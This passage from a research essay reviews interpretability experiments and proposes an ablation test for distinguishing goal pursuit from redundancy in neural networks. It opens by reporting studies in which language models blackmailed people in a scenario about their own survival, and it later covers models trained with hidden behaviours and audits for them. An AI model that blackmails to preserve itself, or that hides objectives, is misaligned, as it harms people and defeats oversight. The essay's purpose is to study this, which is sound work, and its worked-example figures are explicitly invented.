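If the models blackmailed in order to survive, their statements about survival should be hard to remove, and removing them should change what the models do. But in all four models these statements were the easiest kind to remove, taking about one to four interventions, and removing them changed the distribution of actions by only about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, with only two possible actions, a change in one from 50% to 53% would give about 0.002. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest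 that the models decide to blackmail by recognizing an opportunity and planning how to use it, and that the statements about survival are rationalizations of that decision.

This is evidence against taking the stated motive at face value, but it doesn't rule out a motive that the model never states. In another experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, and selected chains of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. When they moved part of such a chain into a prompt without the hint, the model gave the wrong answer more often, and the effect usually grew as they included more sentences. The unmentioned hint had thus influenced the reasoning step by step. A tendency toward self-preservation could have a similar influence, so removing the sentences about it would not necessarily remove the tendency.

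The return of a planning sentence is not strong evidence of a goal either. After the deletion, the model still has the prompt and all of its earlier reasoning, so whatever led to the idea the first time can lead to it again. The context doesn't show that a sentence is missing, so the deletion gives the model no information about failure. The model also produces the same idea again, not a new means. A new route to blackmail would be more interesting, but resilience doesn't measure this.

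The method of intervention also affects how persistent a behavior appears. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences usually had little effect on the final decision. Sentences that the model itself might have written at that point had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail completely. They found that models often ignored or quickly overwrote text that didn't fit its context. Someone who used only handwritten sentences might have concluded that the models were determined to blackmail, when part of the apparent persistence came from the artificial wording.

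### Changing an agent's plan or its goal

Agents that act in a simulated world offer better tests, because they can reach the same outcome by visibly different routes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, so planning ahead helps. The network learned by trial and error and had no built-in model of the game to plan with.

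The researchers first trained two linear probes on the network's activations. For each square of the board, one predicted whether the agent would step there and from which direction, and the other predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and which way. The two probes' predictions often formed connected paths from boxes to targets, which the researchers treat as the agent's plan.

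To find out whether the agent used this plan, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then changed its activations at a square by adding the vector that a probe had learned for a particular prediction:

g′ = g + w

where *g* is the activation at that square and *w* is the vector. Along the short route, they added the vector for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the vector for moving in that direction. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent still solved the level and did so by the long route. The table gives the success rates in percent, with random vectors as a control.

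| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path | Same, with random vectors | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This experiment comes closer than the language-model studies to blocking one means to a goal while leaving the goal intact. The agent solved the level even though the researchers had interfered with its plan for the usual route. The recovery is less impressive because they had also pointed the agent toward the alternative, but they did so only at the first step, and the network had to produce the rest of the path.

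The long route was new in that the agent didn't normally take it in that level. But its training had included a huge number of Sokoban moves, so it had probably practiced going around obstacles many times. The experiment shows that the agent can apply a practiced skill when the obstacle is in its own activations rather than on the board. The researchers altered a representation without removing any part of the network, so the results don't show how the agent would respond to an ablation.

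Some evidence suggests that the agent revises its plans. In some of Bush and colleagues' examples, the plan decoded by the probes changes from a short but impossible route to a longer one that works. In others, the plan changes when walls appear or disappear. These are individual cases, and the researchers didn't measure how often revision occurs. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate during the wait. This suggests that it evaluates possible routes before it acts. The agent also sees the board after every move, so its recovery may depend on this feedback. The researchers didn't test this by hiding the board during the interventions.

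The agent's ability to plan also developed during training. The researchers compared checkpoints from the first 50 million steps and found that the agent benefited more from extra thinking time as the probes became better at reading its plans. This increase is more relevant to goals than a rise in the compensated fraction, because it concerns how the agent finds a route to an outcome, but it doesn't show that the agent became better at recovering from damage.

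The Sokoban experiments changed the agent's plan but not its goal, since the boxes still had to reach the targets. Alexander Turner and colleagues came closer to changing the goal in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023). They studied a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese in the upper right part of its mazes, and identified 11 channels in one layer of its network that tracked where the cheese was. By changing activations in those channels, sometimes in just one, they could often draw the mouse toward a different place although the cheese had not moved.

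This resembles editing the destination in a robot's memory, and it is evidence that part of the network represents a target separately from the route. But the control was imperfect, and the mouse was also drawn to the upper right corner whether or not the cheese was there, so its behavior seems to depend on more than one target. The researchers also didn't damage the mouse's usual means of reaching the cheese, so the experiment can't show whether recovery would follow the new target.

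Similar interventions were harder in a language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports experiments in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through a grid toward a goal square. A probe of the model's activations could locate the goal to within about two squares on average, even in the largest grids. The model's moves were mostly consistent with the map the probe decoded. An average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. The paper calls this share "recovery", but it measures how many of the mistakes the model's inaccurate map could explain, and nothing in the model had been damaged.

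The model's behavior also raised doubts about its goal. In some grids, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the instruction to reach the goal square. Someone judging only by the model's movements could easily have concluded that it wanted the key.

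The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a run in which the goal or the agent was in another place. The model's choice of moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the move. Replacing single layers at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect, so a probe can find the goal in a place where changing it doesn't affect the model's behavior. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so a changed move in that case doesn't show that the model stores a goal separately from the input.

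## How could an experiment separate goal pursuit from redundancy?

Researchers have changed the Sokoban agent's plan and the maze mouse's apparent target, but they did not disable a network's usual means of reaching a goal and change that goal in the same experiment. The experiment proposed below would do both by combining existing methods. All results given for it are invented. Researchers would train three networks to do one task equally well, only one of which searches for a way to reach an objective. They would then damage all three networks and compare their recovery.

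### Three matched networks

The task could be to move through grid mazes to a target square, whose position each network receives as a separate input. During training, every route to a target would use corridors and doors. In separate exercises without a target, the networks would also learn to predict that pulling a lever lowers a bridge. They would then have the information needed to use a bridge but would never have practiced crossing one to reach a target.

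The searcher compares possible routes before it moves. The safest choice for this role is a system like MuZero, a game-playing program that explicitly searches through future moves using a learned model of the game. A network that learned to search by itself would be more relevant to the debate about goals, and the Sokoban agent is a candidate. The plans that Bush and colleagues decoded seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several parts growing at once. The agent also formed plans in levels with extra boxes and targets. But the evidence for this kind of search comes from individual examples, so researchers should first check that the test works on a system whose search they programmed.

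The plain imitator learns to copy the searcher's moves in the training mazes. The dropout imitator learns to copy the same moves while dropout disables parts of it. Dropout should remove the same kind of component that the researchers will later ablate, such as a whole attention head, and at least as many at a time, so that the imitator can develop redundancy against that kind of damage.

The networks can succeed equally often and still differ in other ways. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to show some behavior. Both language models showed the same planted quirk 71% of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation while the other answered normally. A logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, turned up words related to the quirk more often in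 the model that answered normally.

The training method can cause such differences. Wang, Bau and Wallace took 80 small models with hidden decision rules and used another method to train each rule into a fresh copy of the original model. The logit lens became more useful for finding the rule mainly where the new method had also preserved more of the model's general abilities. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report a related result from 56 language models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behavior. Models that had learned the behavior from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations.

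This is a problem for the proposed design, because a searcher that learns by trial and error differs from an imitator in how it was trained as well as in whether it searches. Researchers should therefore train both kinds of network by more than one method. They should also compare the networks on other abilities, such as predicting what a lever will do and solving mazes of unfamiliar sizes.

Existing model organisms can't simply replace the searcher, because a planted behavior need not come from a goal. Marks and colleagues (2025) studied how to audit models for hidden objectives. They reported how often the planted behavior appeared but not how well the model kept its general abilities, according to Wang, Bau and Wallace's survey of earlier work. A habit could also produce the behavior at a high rate. To run the experiment on a language model, researchers would first have to show that the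 model finds different ways to reach the planted objective when circumstances change.

### A test of agency before any damage

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to check this. Roughly, it defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

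Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so if the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left reverses these numbers, and a mouse that can learn about the change should start choosing left. The mouse should also start choosing left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way 75% of the time.

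Most trained networks would fail this test. Their weights stay fixed after training, so they keep the same policy when their actions begin to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the network it produces. They also exclude the thermostat, because if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was too cold. A thermostat does respond to the outcome, so their standard is stricter than requiring only such a response.

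A network with fixed weights can pass only if it receives information about the change while it is running, so each network in the proposed experiment would see its recent moves and their results. Researchers could then swap the effects of "left" and "right" and see which networks adjust before the end of the maze. The searcher should adjust if it uses the recent results to predict what its next moves will do. The imitators have had no practice at adjusting, because they have copied moves only from mazes where "left" and "right" had their normal effects. If the searcher fails, it is not a good example of goal pursuit. An imitator that passes has probably learned more than a set of fixed responses.

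### How well a goal predicts behavior

A success rate counts only arrivals and ignores the moves along the way. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that uses every move. It expresses how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the measure is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(D) − log(1/n)]

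where *D* is the action the system takes, *n* is the number of available actions and E is the average over the system's actual choices. π_β is the probability that an imperfect pursuer of the goal would choose that action, and β sets how strongly this imaginary pursuer favors better actions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, because the pursuer's choices are as random as its level of success allows.

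Suppose a mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the goal assigns +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. The best value of β is log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away, because the location of the cheese predicts its behavior equally well.

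MEG depends only on behavior, so it cannot distinguish the searcher from an imitator that copies it perfectly. This also makes it a good check on whether the intact networks match. After a change of goal, researchers can use it to see whether the old or the new target better predicts a damaged network's moves, even if the network reaches neither.

The mazes should have a small target, because reaching a large one is weaker evidence of goal pursuit. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a grid from one square to four, the score for the intended goal fell because more policies could do well. Mazes with many wrong turns avoid this problem, though the score still depends on which goals the researchers think to test.

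### Damaging the means and the goal separately

To ablate a means, researchers need components that the network uses for its usual route but does not need for moving in general. They should check that the ablation would cause a wrong turn if the other components kept their original outputs. Otherwise, a network could appear to recover from an ablation that hardly affected it.

To find where the network represents its goal, researchers could change the target input and look for components whose activity changes in the same way whichever route the network takes. They would then edit those components in the intact network to represent a new target and check whether the network heads for it. In each network, they would ablate the components used to reach the target, the goal representation, and both together.

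Researchers should run each ablation at several strengths, as Ahmad and colleagues did in their dose study. They also need many random ablations that do as much damage as the targeted ones. In the Sokoban experiment, the random vectors were about the same size as the targeted ones, but how often they made the agent take the long path had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points. A single random vector could have shown almost no effect or a very large one. Gong and colleagues also chose their matched controls on one set of prompts and tested them on another, so that a chance match on the first set would not decide the result.

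Another control would test whether recovery depends on feedback. When an ablation makes the network fail to open a door, researchers could give it a false view of the maze in which the door is open. A network that changes its route because its input shows the failure should then stop recovering. The false view would not affect a backup that restores the right move within the same forward pass, because the network would already have opened the door.

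### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives predictions for four measures after an ablation of the means. The predictions are inferences from the three hypotheses, and each assumes that the network still has some route available.

| Measure | Search for a goal | Redundancy from dropout | Imitation without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery by familiar routes | High | High, for the kinds of damage that dropout rehearsed | Lower, though the network's design may provide some spare routes |
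| Recovery by routes never used in training | High, if the network can predict where they lead | Low | Low |
| Recovery after the goal changes | Reaches the new target, including by new routes | Reaches the new target where a practiced route leads there | The same, but less often |
| Response to ablation strength | Keeps the usual route until another becomes better | Compensates in proportion to the lost signal | Gets steadily worse, with little compensation |

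Ablating the goal representation should have a different effect. If the searcher stores its target in one component, removing that component should end the pursuit even though every route is still open. A network that has only learned which move goes with which view of the maze may have no such component. However, either imitator could also store a target, because the searcher's moves depend on one.

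The response to ablation strength is the hardest of the four to interpret. A network has to choose one move at a time, so even a gradual change in its scores will produce a sudden change of route when one score overtakes another. A sudden switch is therefore not enough to indicate search. It would be more informative to test whether the switching point depends on how much worse the alternative route is.

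Suppose the usual route takes 10 moves, and an ablation makes one of them work only with probability *r*, where each failed attempt uses up a move. The route then takes 9 + 1/*r* moves on average. If the bridge route takes 14 moves in one maze and 11 in a second, it becomes the better choice when *r* falls below 0.2 in the first and below 0.5 in the second. A searcher that can estimate *r* from its failed attempts should therefore switch after milder damage in the second maze, while a backup that responds only to the missing signal should respond to the same amount of damage in both.

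### A worked comparison

Suppose researchers test the damaged networks on two sets of mazes. In one set, another familiar corridor leads to the target. In the other, the only remaining route is over a bridge. They count only mazes that the intact network solves and in which the ablation disables its usual route. Recovery is the share of these mazes in which the damaged network still reaches the target.

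| Network | Recovery by familiar routes | Recovery by new routes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Dropout imitator | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Plain imitator | 40% | 25% | 15 points |

The searcher and the dropout imitator recover equally well by familiar routes, but they differ clearly in how much recovery drops when they have to use an unfamiliar one. The searcher loses little of its ability to recover, while the dropout imitator loses most of it.

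The evidence for goal pursuit is a high rate of recovery by new routes together with a small gap. A small gap isn't enough by itself, because a network that never recovered would have no gap at all. The plain imitator's gap is almost as small as the searcher's, but only because the imitator recovers poorly in both sets.

With 200 mazes in each set, the 50-point difference between the searcher's gap and the dropout imitator's gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points. That margin covers only the choice of mazes. With one network of each kind, the result could still be an accident of a single training run, so researchers should train several of each. They should also design many of the mazes separately. Bush and colleagues made each set of 200 test levels by reflecting and rotating 25 originals. This varies a maze well without changing its difficulty, but 200 related levels provide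 less information than 200 independent ones.

The bridge mazes might also be harder than the corridor mazes for reasons unrelated to the ablation. To check, researchers could leave the networks intact and block the usual route with a wall. If the searcher then reached the target in 85% of the bridge mazes and the dropout imitator in 30%, the imitator's poor recovery would come from a general inability to find new routes. On the bridge mazes, the wall would separate the two networks slightly better than the ablation did. Ablation also tests whether the searcher can find a new route when the obstacle is inside the network and doesn't appear in its input.

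### Repeating the test during training

To find out whether goal pursuit grows during training, researchers could repeat the comparison at successive checkpoints. They should compare networks when they reach the same success rate, for example 70%, 85% or 95%, because imitators may learn faster than a network that learns by trial and error. Frequent checkpoints make this possible, such as those Bush and colleagues saved after every million moves for the first 50 million.

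The searcher must be a network that learns to search, because a programmed search is present from the beginning. Suppose its gap shrinks from 50 points to 10 as its success rises, because it gets better at using new routes, while the dropout imitator's gap stays near 60. That would be much better evidence of a developing goal than a rise in the compensated fraction. Components may change roles during training, which could be mistaken for a change in recovery, so researchers would reselect the components to ablate at each checkpoint and also follow a fixed set.

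### How the experiment could mislead

Suppose a network has several fixed routes that all read one stored target. It would follow a changed goal and recover well by familiar routes, so it would look like a searcher on two of the four measures. It would still do badly when only a bridge led to the new target.

Joint ablations can help identify these fixed routes. If ablating either of two corridor routes lowers success by 5 points and ablating both lowers it by 60, each route can probably replace the other. If the maze also has a bridge, the searcher should lose much less than 60 points, because it can use the bridge when both corridor routes are gone.

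An imitator that generalizes well can also look like it is searching. It might learn to move toward the target through any open square, which would take it over some bridges without comparing routes. The test should therefore include bridges that first lead away from the target and others that lead to dead ends. Extra computing time before the first move should help a searcher more than a network that follows a simple rule.

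The imitators might also learn to search, since searching could be the best way to predict what a searcher will do. An imitator that searched would recover by new routes too, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the test can't detect search. They could try to prevent this by allowing the imitators less computation per move, but that might not work. The Sokoban agent normally runs its layers three times per move, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning even in versions that run them only once, and in a residual network. The names "searcher" and "imitator" describe how researchers trained the networks, so researchers need the test of agency to find out what each one learned.

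An ablation can fail to distinguish the networks if it pushes activations outside their normal range. Ahmad and colleagues saw responses level off beyond that range. A searcher that could recover from a realistic loss might still fail because its later layers receive values they have never processed. Researchers could replace the ablated activations with values from similar mazes in which the usual route is closed. They should also check that the damaged network can still do simple things, such as reaching a target on the next square.

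The most difficult problem is finding the goal. In the grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, a probe could locate the goal in places where editing the activations had no effect on the model's moves. The information can also move or change form. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterward, and the goal became harder to find. If researchers ablated the component the probe had identified and nothing happened, they might conclude that the model had no goal or had several copies of it, when they had only ablated the wrong place. They should therefore first check that editing the same component redirects the intact network.

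Researchers may also be wrong about what the goal is. The same model was attracted to useless keys. When two equally short routes led to the goal square and one contained a key, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. Editing a representation of the key could change the model's route, and researchers might take this as proof that the key is its goal. Kenton and colleagues suggest a test for distinguishing what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. In their example, the mouse cares about its position only because it affects whether it gets the cheese. If position no longer affected that, the mouse would stop adapting to how slippery the ice is. Researchers could likewise make keys useless, let the network learn this, and see whether it still changes its route when they move the key. If it does, the network may value the key for its own sake, or it may have kept a habit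 from training.

A goal can also be broader than it appears. In the grid with the enlarged goal area, the best policy was to go to the nearest goal squares, so the agent seemed to pursue only those. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, which predict behavior only in familiar conditions. In the maze experiment, researchers could start the network in different places and block the squares it usually reaches. If it then goes to another square in the same area, they should count that as success, even though the network would fail a recovery test based on the original square.
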